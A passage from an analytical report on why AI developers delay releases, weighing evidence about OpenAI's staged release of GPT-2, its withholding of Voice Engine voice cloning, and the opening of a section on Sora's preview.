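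Test 5 comes closest to the question in the definition, because the other tasks really are gone. If a company has the computers and a working product but still withholds it from customers, each further month of delay is evidence of either safety concerns or deliberate scarcity. The product may also have been neglected because managers moved the staff to a more profitable project, which from outside looks the same as withholding it on principle. Signs of continuing work, such as new testers or a published safeguard, help to tell the two apart.

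A rival's launch (test 6) changes what withholding achieves but gives the company no extra computing capacity. So if the company releases its own version within days, it could have done so earlier and was choosing not to. The test is better at ruling out limited capacity or an unfinished product than at separating sincere caution from publicity, because a sincere company may also decide that its restraint no longer protects anyone. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to three steps before it adjusts its requirements to a rival's release: confirming that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and checking that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A quiet release would break that commitment, though it dates only from April 2025. The test also requires the rival's product to be a real equivalent, because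 a worse one may change very little about what withholding achieves.

The cause of a delay can also change from month to month. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit on its own research as other bottlenecks diminish, and the same can happen with a launch. A company might withhold a model over misuse in spring, solve that problem by summer and then wait for chips in the autumn. The release date depends on the last constraint to be lifted, and evidence from the day of the announcement reveals little about which one that was.

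### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The best evidence is conduct that outsiders can observe, such as who can use the model and on what terms, because a company cannot easily stage it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this property fakeability, meaning how difficult it is to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. A statement that a model needs more testing is easy to fake, but turning away paying customers for a year is not, provided that the company could have served them.

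Dated conditions for release are the best documentary evidence of why a company delayed. The company wrote them before it knew how the work would turn out, so it could not fit them to the result, and anyone can check them later. They are also what CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a costly signal, meaning a statement or action whose sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. A vague condition such as "after further safety work" commits the company to almost nothing, so it has little to lose by backing down. With a specific condition, such as "after outside testers have tried to defeat the consent check", a journalist can ask whether the company met it.

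A system card that dates its tests can show whether testing was still under way shortly before the launch. But the company usually publishes the card with the product, after it has decided how to explain the delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that cards vary substantially, often leave out details of method and sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them. It added that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

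Insider accounts are harder to weigh. An engineer who sat in the launch meetings can identify the task that was holding up the release, which no outsider can do. But the engineer may have seen only one team's work, and may be biased by loyalty or resentment. A named account with dates, from someone who risks a job or a lawsuit to give it, deserves nearly as much weight as a system card, while an anonymous remark about the general mood deserves much less.

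Executives know more than almost anyone about the schedule, but their public remarks rank last as evidence because they are so easy to make. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that in 2026 Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with paused training work until the new requirements were met. In effect, she was claiming that those requirements determined the length of the delay. Her remark is specific and may well be accurate, but it also presents the company as acting responsibly just after a damaging incident. A remark that embarrasses the company, such as an admission that chips are short, is stronger evidence because an executive has less reason to invent it.

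The internal schedule would settle most cases, but outsiders almost never see it. GAO recommends keeping the original target schedule as a baseline and measuring progress against it. A researcher would need that baseline and the later updates to see which task slipped and whether the launch date moved with it. Brundage and colleagues list other records that stay inside companies unless an auditor gains access, including computing allocations, release checklists, logs of concerns that staff escalated, and minutes of decisions. Even fairly simple quantities are hard to estimate from outside. Experts put OpenAI's spending on computing to investigate the Hugging Face hack at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

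Auditors could better identify the cause of a delay. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, and even the second, which takes months, would include records of computing use and interviews with staff from safety, policy and product teams. They caution that auditors at the two lower levels are more likely to catch a company's mistakes than deliberate deception, and that audits designed to rule out deception are not yet feasible. They designed the scheme to check claims about safety and security, so an auditor would have to ask specifically what the company was waiting for the day before launch.

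## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI documented the GPT-2 delay unusually fully in public, though no auditor examined it. The company explained its decision at each of the four releases, and from August it also published a long technical report on the risks. Its reasons changed over the course of the releases. Other people trained similar models in the meantime, so outsiders can partly check what the withholding achieved.

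### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of GPT, which the same team had published some months earlier. It had more than ten times as many parameters, and OpenAI trained it on more than ten times as much text, from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 was right 63% of the time. The previous record was 59%, and people score above 95%. The model also made strange mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

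In February OpenAI attributed its decision to "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The possible misuses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, though, and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. OpenAI promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months and named no conditions for releasing the full model.

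OpenAI did not mention a staged release in its February announcement. It set out that method in May, when it released the next size up, a model with 355 million parameters. It judged this model's misuse risk to be higher than the smallest model's but substantially lower than the full model's, and believed that many others could already train something similar. It also published about 250,000 sample texts per model and setting, so that researchers could study the larger models' output without having the weights.

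OpenAI released the 774 million parameter model in August. It now planned to release the full model "in a few months", although findings from a research partner or malicious use of the 774M model could change the plan. Release had become the default, whereas in February the full model was to stay private until OpenAI decided otherwise. OpenAI judged that nothing had gone wrong and released the full model's weights on 5 November.

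### What the nine months produced

OpenAI shared its larger models with research partners at Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism. According to the summary in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, partners had to show OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and needed its written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI therefore chose who would look for dangers in its model and had some control over what they published, although the published findings were not flattering to it. Sharing the models more widely would have let more people examine them, but OpenAI warned that each additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely.

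#### Could readers tell?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether people believe news articles written by GPT-2. In one group of readers, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI's technical report gives different figures for the early work, about 66% for the 355M model and about 75% for the two larger ones, with the latter statistically similar to the real articles. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but readers evidently found hand-picked samples nearly as credible as real articles.

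A follow-up study removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest models, all starting from the first sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

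The average score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although the researchers expected it would be with more participants. The full model's best stories received perfect marks from 19 of its 200 readers, compared with 14 for the 774M model. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. In their written comments, some suspected fake news, but nobody suspected that a machine had written the story.

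These results come from stories about a single news event, and the researchers reported no score for a real article read under the same conditions. The results are better evidence of differences between the models than of how much damage any of them could do.

#### Could software tell?

OpenAI also built detectors. The simplest, published in May, classified a text by the words and pairs of words it contained. On an equal mix of real and generated texts, where guessing would score 50%, it was 88% accurate for the smallest model and 74% accurate for the full model. When the generator was restricted to the 40 most likely next words, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%. By November OpenAI had retrained another language model, RoBERTa, to identify the full model's output with about 95% accuracy, though it was less reliable on short texts.

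An accuracy of 95% falls well short of the 99.9% to 99.99% that OpenAI thought a working system would probably need. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and software wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990, or about one in eleven flagged posts. A propagandist can also retrain the generator to evade detection. When OpenAI tested a method that used GPT-2 itself as the detector, retraining the generator on Amazon reviews cut the accuracy from between 83% and 85% to 76%.

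#### Would anyone misuse it?

The Middlebury researchers retrained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and compared the output with the originals. Each copy quickly picked up its source's vocabulary and mostly kept to its ideology, though it occasionally produced an opponent's argument. GROVER, an existing detector, labelled only a small share of the retrained models' text as machine-written, but it almost never mislabelled human writing. The researchers argued that even a few detections could therefore justify suspicion of an account that posts a great deal.

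OpenAI monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 for things like spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. These people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussions to media coverage of the February announcement, so its warning probably prompted some of the interest in misuse. The monitoring could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

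### Whether the findings decided the release

The August and November posts allow a direct comparison of how OpenAI used the same kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | OpenAI's view in August | OpenAI's view in November |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility to readers | Almost as convincing as real articles, a reason for caution | Full model barely more convincing than the 774M model, a reason to release |
| Automatic detection | Accuracy in the low to mid-90s, below what a working system needs | About 95%, still too low to rely on alone |
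| Extremist propaganda | Middlebury's research still under way | Retraining GPT-2 for propaganda works |
| Misuse in practice | Misuse of the 774M model could change the plan | No strong evidence of misuse |
| Other developers' models | No public model of the same size | Larger models already public |

In August OpenAI considered how convincing GPT-2 was, and in November it considered how much more convincing the full model was than the one it had already released, so its two uses of the credibility research do not contradict each other. The November comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish one more model, but OpenAI had set that baseline itself by publishing the 774M model. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M model, and only 0.19 of that came from the step up from 774M. A developer that releases models in small enough steps can always find that the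 next one adds little, even if the total increase is large.

Detection had hardly improved by November, and the Middlebury work had confirmed a danger that OpenAI feared in February. Neither result favoured releasing the model, but the lack of visible misuse and the arrival of other developers' models did. So OpenAI seems to have already intended the release and found no reason in the research to stop it. The research may still have affected the date, since the Cornell and Middlebury reports are dated October 2019 and the full model came out within weeks, as one would expect if OpenAI was waiting for its partners to finish.

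OpenAI also said that, although larger models had come out since August, it had kept to its plan in order to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, withholding GPT-2 could no longer keep comparable technology out of circulation, so the company was partly practising a procedure for more powerful models.

### Replications and larger models

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that copying the model would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. The original GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and he multiplied that by ten, which meant renting ten eight-processor servers for a month at about $5,300 each. He thought another organisation would need at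 least a couple of months to copy the model.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most had not published the result. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size in about a week on Google's specialised AI chips, as he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He announced that he would publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

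Leahy's copy performed poorly. With OpenAI's help, he measured its perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. On LAMBADA it scored 109, against GPT-2's 8.6. In his *Addendum* he doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still held it back, because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would have undermined his argument for caution. His experience supports OpenAI's claim that withholding gained time, since the right hardware and a published paper were not enough to copy the model quickly.

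The delay lost most of its protective value in late August, when a team at Brown University published its own 1.5 billion parameter version of GPT-2, including the weights, days after OpenAI released the 774M model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had built it by adapting the code for GROVER. They valued the computing, which Google had supplied through a research programme, at about $50,000, which was Howard's figure. The copy performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. They argued that many others could replicate GPT-2, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

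Anyone could therefore download a model like GPT-2 about six months after the announcement, but OpenAI withheld its own for at least nine more weeks. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown work as a case of model replication because it showed that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could also have replicated the model.

Larger companies were also training models as large as GPT-2 or larger. By August, NVIDIA had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, though this did not in itself make the model public. Salesforce released CTRL, which was about the size of GPT-2 and easier to steer towards a chosen style, such as a news story or a review. Google published T5, with up to 11 billion parameters, in October. OpenAI did not name the larger models it had in mind.

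Some developers copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which built GROVER, initially shared its large versions only with selected researchers. Hugging Face decided not to release a large model of its own, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version the same size as models already public. These decisions show that other specialists either took the risk seriously or wanted to appear to.

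### The argument over the announcement

Most of the criticism came within days of the February announcement, long before any of these results. Howard wrote that academic specialists in language processing were largely hostile. They said the model was only a larger version of known technology and that OpenAI had kept it private to generate hype.

OpenAI's handling of the press made the suspicion worse. It had emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, which led to a wave of simultaneous stories about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next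 Web paraphrased Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and NVIDIA, as saying that fake news about AI worried her more than fake news written by it.

Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. He thought the critics had missed the point about novelty, since showing that something is possible is often the most important step, and every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He also approved of a warning period, as in computer security, where people who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details. But he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000 on its own copy, while small organisations that might build defences could not.

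Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an open letter urging release. He mainly worried about astroturfing, the faking of public support. Fake comments in an earlier campaign against US internet regulation were easy to spot because their wording was nearly identical, but a model like GPT-2 could write endless variations cheaply. Like Howard, he accepted that large companies and governments could train their own model, and he expected a public copy within months. But he thought the delay would give lawmakers some chance to respond, and that the field should practise on a case where little was at stake.

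Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered critics on Twitter that part of the idea was to have this conversation and find better approaches. The company also said that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe, and that its concern was text generators in general. Zelikman quoted Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, who regretted that outside tinkerers could not build things with the model but thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far.

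Later evidence favours the critics' view that withholding the model could give little protection. OpenAI concluded that its staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skill and resources, and its monitoring found them less of an immediate threat than it had thought. Governments and skilled criminals could do the most damage, but they could also train their own model. But OpenAI could not have known in February how little the less skilled groups would do, and it could not have recalled the weights if it had guessed wrong.

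### Safety or publicity

OpenAI could have released the full model's weights in February but chose not to. A shortage of computers cannot explain the delay, because OpenAI would not have had to run the published model for anyone. Unfinished work is also a poor explanation. GPT-2 was a research model rather than a product, OpenAI published smaller versions of it on the first day, and it mentioned no improvement to the full model in its later posts.

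The remaining explanations are safety and publicity, and the evidence for publicity is mostly about the announcement. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, considered the accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. He noted that OpenAI had actively sought coverage and, as a non-profit, could turn attention into donations. Outsiders could not rule out that influence and money were its main motives. He believed OpenAI was sincere largely because he knew many of the people involved, which outsiders cannot use as evidence. But he thought the question of how to publish risky research deserved an answer whatever OpenAI's motives.

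Some of OpenAI's conduct is hard to explain as publicity. It published hundreds of unselected samples and said how many attempts each hand-picked one had taken, which makes a model look less impressive. The announcement made headlines on 14 February, but OpenAI then spent nine months negotiating legal agreements, watching forums and testing detectors. It also published results that made its final decision harder to defend, such as the Middlebury study. However, OpenAI lost no sales by withholding GPT-2, because it was not selling the model. It did face hostility from other researchers, probably more than it had expected.

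Publicity explains how OpenAI announced GPT-2 better than it explains why the full release took nine months. OpenAI seems to have chosen the delay deliberately on safety grounds, though by the autumn it was more useful as practice for future releases than as protection against misuse.

### Later judgements

Many AI researchers remained uncomfortable with withholding research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers that used GPT-2 as its main example of the controversy, found that respondents thought sharing research should be encouraged but not required. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly. Those who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support reviewing papers for risk before publication.

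The delay also postponed useful applications. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a case study by Newman in which a doctor at Imperial College London took only 24 hours to adapt the released model to write accurate scientific abstracts. This could have happened much earlier had OpenAI published everything at once. Newman also observed that partial releases make it harder for independent researchers to evaluate a model. The partnerships only partly solved this problem, because they included only four institutions.

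Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing it to financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still go broke by acting too soon. *GPT2 five years on* quotes his conclusion that it is better to argue for a few policies that are useful in any future than to bet on one confident prediction of risk. Willison added that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. That figure shows how quickly this kind of protection expires, but it is little help in judging whether six months of warning was worth having in 2019.

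The argument over GPT-2 resumed in 2025, when OpenAI and Miles Brundage disagreed about the history of its release. Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release, insisted that no part of the decision was based on expecting advanced AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Brundage also objected that OpenAI was now treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

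The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. In them, OpenAI wrote about spam, impersonation and disinformation, and about the need to settle publication norms early, but didn't mention a sudden leap. However, it called the last stage a test case, which fits the 2025 claim that OpenAI was practising on a weak model. Brundage's description of a gradual release with lessons at each step is accurate from May onwards, but the February announcement contained no such plan.

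Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that releasing models to learn from them works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. GPT-2's release came close to this, because people had months to examine each version, which was two to three times the size of the one before. Trager doubted that OpenAI could do the same with later systems, which might differ greatly from their predecessors.

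## Voice Engine and the withholding of voice cloning

With Voice Engine, unlike GPT-2, OpenAI could keep selling the model's output while it withheld voice cloning.

### How the model copies a voice

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the company trained the model on recordings of speech paired with transcripts. The model learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make when reading a text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and style. It could then read a text aloud as different kinds of speakers would.

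To clone a voice, a user supplies 15 seconds of someone's speech, a transcript of it and a new text. In a process called diffusion, the model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until the remaining sound resembles that person reading the new text. The sample guides the process but does not change the model's weights, so OpenAI does no extra training for each speaker. The clone keeps the speaker's accent, so a French speaker's clone speaks English with a French accent.

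Voice Engine uses the same weights for every voice, so adding a voice costs OpenAI little more than handling a short audio file. If each new voice needed its own training run, OpenAI would have to pay for the run, store the altered weights and load them whenever somebody used the voice. Jeff Harris of OpenAI's product staff told TechCrunch that the company does not keep the audio file, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*.

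### A model already in use

OpenAI put Voice Engine into ChatGPT's Voice Mode in September 2023 and into a text-to-speech API in November. Professional actors recorded a 15-second sample for each of the API's six preset voices. Willison (2024) wrote in *8th June 2024* that he was surprised to learn this, although he had built a tool on that API and knew that short samples could produce good clones. Each preset voice was technically a clone, so OpenAI was already using the feature it withheld, with consenting actors.

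A lack of serving capacity is an unlikely cause of the delay. OpenAI was already selling speech in preset voices to any developer, and a sentence in a cloned voice should need about as much computing as the same sentence in a preset one. A surge of new customers could still have strained its computers, but OpenAI could have set a quota.

The evidence on how polished the clones were is less complete. OpenAI chose its actors through a process that began in May 2023 and could reject any clone that sounded wrong, whereas a customer might upload a phone call with traffic in the background. Everyday recordings could work. OpenAI said doctors restored a young patient's voice using a video made for a school project, but the company picked which examples to publish. Even in late 2026, it advised customers to record in a quiet room, 7 to 8 inches from a professional microphone, because small differences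 in the sample can change the result. Salama claimed in December 2025 that newer models produced more natural clones, closer to the original speaker and more accurate across dialects, so there had been room for improvement. OpenAI had still been prepared to sell clones of the 2024 standard.

Support costs are harder to assess. OpenAI needs one contract with one actor for a preset voice, but with cloning somebody has to check that each speaker agreed, respond to people who hear their own voice in an advertisement, and cut off customers who break the rules. These costs, which are partly safety costs, grow with the number of customers, and OpenAI has not published them.

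### The launch that OpenAI cut back

OpenAI had planned to add voice cloning to its API on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025). It would have started with 100 developers whose apps offered a "social benefit" or showed "innovative and responsible" uses. Part of this account is supported by The Japan Times (2024), which says OpenAI told reporters at a March briefing that as many as 100 developers would get the tool through an application process. When OpenAI announced the preview on 29 March, about ten developers had access.

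The company had also set prices. Slator cites TechCrunch's estimate of about $1 for an hour of speech and compares it with ElevenLabs, a competitor that charged $11 a month for 100,000 characters of text. Assuming 150 words a minute and six characters a word, an hour of speech takes 54,000 characters, which would cost roughly $6 at ElevenLabs. BGR lists OpenAI's prices as $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for standard quality and $30 for high quality. The unit was probably characters, because $15 per million characters comes to 81 cents an hour, close to TechCrunch's estimate.

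A spokesperson said that OpenAI had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers, but the report does not describe their objections. OpenAI had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023 and testing it privately with partners since late that year, so it had known of general worries about cloned voices for months. Something may have changed in March, or the company may have taken the objections more seriously once a launch was close.

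OpenAI seems to have cut back the launch because of risk, although the spokesperson did not distinguish risk to the public from risk to OpenAI. Increasing the number of developers from ten to 100 would hardly have strained a service that was already open to all API customers. OpenAI had also settled on a date, a name and a price, so it presumably thought the product was good enough to sell.

Publicity is a poor explanation for the cut, because OpenAI could have postponed the pilot without showing the public anything. It may have influenced the company's decision to post impressive samples with a warning, since OpenAI had already briefed reporters and saying nothing might have looked worse. AP's *OpenAI reveals Voice Engine* reported that the company had applied to trademark the name just over a week before the preview. It applied after the planned launch date had passed, which suggests that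 it still expected to use the name commercially.

The cancelled launch would have given voice cloning to only 100 approved developers, leaving access for ordinary customers to a later decision. The cut in March explains why about 90 developers did not get access that spring, but not why a typical API customer still lacked it in late 2026.

### The conditions of 2024 and the rules of 2026

In its March 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it believed any broad deployment of synthetic voices should come with two safeguards. One would check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service. The other, a "no-go voice list", would detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Engadget's *OpenAI says it can clone a voice from just 15 seconds* described the list as a definite feature of the eventual product, which is firmer than OpenAI's wording.

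OpenAI also encouraged four changes in society:

- Banks should stop using voices to confirm customers' identities.
- Policymakers should explore ways to protect people's voices.
- The public should learn what AI can fake.
- Developers should improve techniques for tracing where a recording came from.

It did not make release depend on any of these changes, or say how much progress would be enough.

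The table compares the arrangements of March 2024 with OpenAI's documentation and its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on 13 November. By then the company offered two ways to make a voice, from a recording or from a written description, with quite different rules for each.

| March 2024 | Late 2026: voice from a recording | Late 2026: voice from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted: a check that the speaker knowingly takes part | Recorded consent phrase, and a sample that matches the speaker | No recording to check; rules forbid copying a person's voice without consent |
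| Wanted: a list that blocks voices like those of prominent people | None in the public documentation | None in the public documentation; rules forbid asking for a named person or public figure |
| Partners had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and OpenAI watermarked it | The guide refers customers to a separate agreement for further terms | Customers must tell listeners and leave any watermark in place |
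| Partners could not let individual users make their own voices | At most 20 voices per organisation | At most 100 per organisation, including any made for its customers |
| A few trusted partners had access | Eligible customers only, through the sales team | Every API customer |

OpenAI seems to have met the first condition for voices made from recordings. The speaker must read a fixed sentence of consent, available in 16 languages, and the upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. OpenAI also rejects a sample if the voice does not match the one in the consent recording. These checks should stop a fraudster who has only a clip of the victim from social media. He could forge the consent sentence with another company's cloning tool, but he would then already have a clone of the victim's voice.

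The speaker consents to OpenAI making a synthetic model of the voice but does not name the business that will use it. Microsoft, which sells a similar service, has speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will use the recordings. Microsoft's version would be more useful as evidence to an actor who later objects to an advertisement, though a contract with the advertiser would matter more than either statement.

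#### Whether a barred-voice list exists

The documentation and service terms don't mention a list of barred voices. OpenAI may have one that it doesn't discuss, or may cover the subject in the Text-to-Speech Supplemental Agreement, which also applies to customers who clone from recordings. The public record therefore shows only that OpenAI has not announced the list it wanted in 2024.

A list of public figures whose voices can't be cloned would be harder to build than the consent check. The consent check compares two recordings that should come from the same person, while enforcing a list means comparing every new voice with everyone on it. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in 1,000 comparisons, a list of 1,000 public figures would produce at least one false match for about 63% of innocent customers. The error rate would have to fall to about one in a million for the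 list to stop only one innocent customer in 1,000. OpenAI would also have to decide who counts as prominent, and what to do about customers who naturally sound like someone on the list.

The consent check makes the list less important for voices made from recordings, because a customer cannot easily get a senator to read the sentence. It gives no protection when a voice is made from a written description, a feature that opened to all API customers on 16 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A user could leave out the senator's name and describe his pitch, accent, age and hoarseness, adjusting the wording after each attempt. The result would probably be a much cruder imitation than a clone, but OpenAI warns that different customers may end up with similar voices. This is the company's broadest release of new voices, and the one where a list would help most.

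### When cloning became available

The first sign of voice cloning for customers is a 15 December 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* announcing support for custom voices for eligible customers. The entry came 626 days after the preview and a week before Salama's post about "broader access". The feature does not appear in earlier entries, which go back to October 2024.

Salama's phrase implies that some customers already had access, but OpenAI has not said when they got it. In March 2025, OpenAI was still "exploring ways" to let developers bring their own voices. BGR, relying partly on a statement OpenAI had given TechCrunch, reported in May 2025 that only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine. Access beyond the partners therefore probably began between the spring and December of 2025.

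The feature has the name OpenAI chose for the cancelled launch, but it works with newer speech models. Voice Engine itself may never have gone on sale for cloning. By June 2024 OpenAI was describing it as a previous model that lacked some of GPT-4o's audio abilities, and had decided to restrict GPT-4o to preset voices as well. Because the restriction carried over to the newer model, a policy on cloning explains it more easily than a fault in Voice Engine.

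Salama said OpenAI limited the feature to eligible customers so that it would be used safely. OpenAI has since raised the cap on voice samples from 30 seconds, in an earlier version of its guide, to 60 seconds by late October 2026. Longer samples may improve a clone, but they don't give more customers access.

### Whether withholding protected anyone

Fraudsters in 2024 could already get voice cloning without OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that several start-ups sold it, some of it to the general public. Authorities in New Hampshire were investigating automated calls, made without Voice Engine, that had reached thousands of voters shortly before the presidential primary with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

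OpenAI's lower price would have made little difference to crimes like these. At the rates above, five minutes of cloned speech would cost about 8 cents from OpenAI and 50 cents from ElevenLabs, and neither sum would deter someone trying to steal thousands of dollars. A recorded political message costs even less per listener, because the caller generates it once and plays it to everyone.

Ease of use is a better argument for withholding voice cloning. BGR's Chris Smith argued that ordinary people would misuse it if OpenAI put it in ChatGPT, as he thought they had misused the company's new image generator to make deepfakes. People who would never look for a specialist cloning service might try one in an app already on their phone. That argument applies to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's plan for March 2024 was a pilot with 100 developers chosen by the company, who would have posed a much smaller risk.

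Smith also cited unnamed reports that AI voice cloning was the third fastest-growing scam of 2024. The ranking does not give the number of victims or the tools that criminals used. If it is right, these scams grew while OpenAI was withholding its own cloning tool from the public. The ranking does not show whether a release would have increased that growth.

### Fear of blame

Withholding Voice Engine may have done more for OpenAI than for the public. A fake clip of a politician's voice would have drawn more attention if it had been traced to the maker of ChatGPT than to a little-known start-up. Smith suggested that the company might have wanted to avoid controversy in an election year. Later in 2024, OpenAI had a dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson over one of ChatGPT's voices, and VentureBeat recalled it when the company released new speech models in March 2025. The dispute came too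 late to explain the cut in March 2024, but it gave OpenAI another reason to be careful with real people's voices.

OpenAI's 2026 service terms are direct evidence that the company considers its own legal exposure. OpenAI normally promises to protect API customers against certain claims, such as a lawsuit alleging that the model's output infringes someone's copyright. This promise doesn't cover voices made from descriptions, so customers bear that risk themselves. However, OpenAI also excludes its beta services, and the voice exclusion dates from more than two years after the preview, so it is weak evidence about what worried the company in 2024.

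Selling only to eligible customers is consistent with either motive. A large company with an account director has a reputation to lose and has signed a contract, so it is less likely to clone a stranger's voice and easier to hold responsible if it does.

### The election and the long silence

The 2024 US election may have affected OpenAI's decision in March of that year, when it described the risks as "especially top of mind in an election year", but it doesn't explain the length of the wait. If the election had been the main obstacle, the company could have reopened its pilot after the vote on 5 November. The first entry about custom voices came more than 13 months after the vote, and the restriction was still in place two years after it. Eighteen days before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, OpenAI let every API customer make voices from descriptions.

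The missing safeguard doesn't explain the delay well either. It consisted of a fixed sentence and a comparison of two recordings, which hardly seems like 20 months' work for the company that had built Voice Engine. OpenAI also didn't open cloning to everyone once it had the safeguard.

Low commercial priority may explain much of the silence. At $1 an hour, a million hours of cloned speech would have brought in about $1 million. OpenAI also had other audio products to build. Its changelog lists a service for live spoken conversations in October 2024, new speech models in March 2025 and a cheaper conversation model in October 2025. The low priority may itself have reflected the risk, if the company decided that cloning would earn too little to justify the trouble.

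OpenAI's statement to TechCrunch is some evidence that safety work continued. The company said it was learning from its partners how to improve the model's "usefulness and safety", and listed uses such as speech therapy and video game characters. But it did not publish results from these trials comparable to its reports on GPT-2. After the June 2024 post, outsiders had very little basis for judging whether the company was still learning from the testing.

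OpenAI also changed which uses it emphasised. In March 2024 its examples included health workers in remote areas and people who cannot speak. Salama's December 2025 announcement was about customer support agents and brand avatars, which bring in paying corporate customers and need only a few voices each. Livox, one of the 2024 partners, makes communication apps for people with disabilities. Under the documented limit of 20 voices made from recordings, a company like Livox could give only 20 of its users their own voice.

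## Sora's ten months from preview to product

OpenAI was already selling synthetic speech when it withheld voice cloning, but it had no video product before December 2024. A shortage of computing power or an unfinished model could therefore have delayed Sora's release as easily as a safety concern. OpenAI's staff gave all three reasons during 2024.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

On 15 February 2024, the day OpenAI previewed Sora, a spokesperson said the company did not plan to make it broadly available soon because it was still working on safety issues, namely misinformation, hateful content, bias and the labelling of AI-generated video (Axios, *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts*, 2024).

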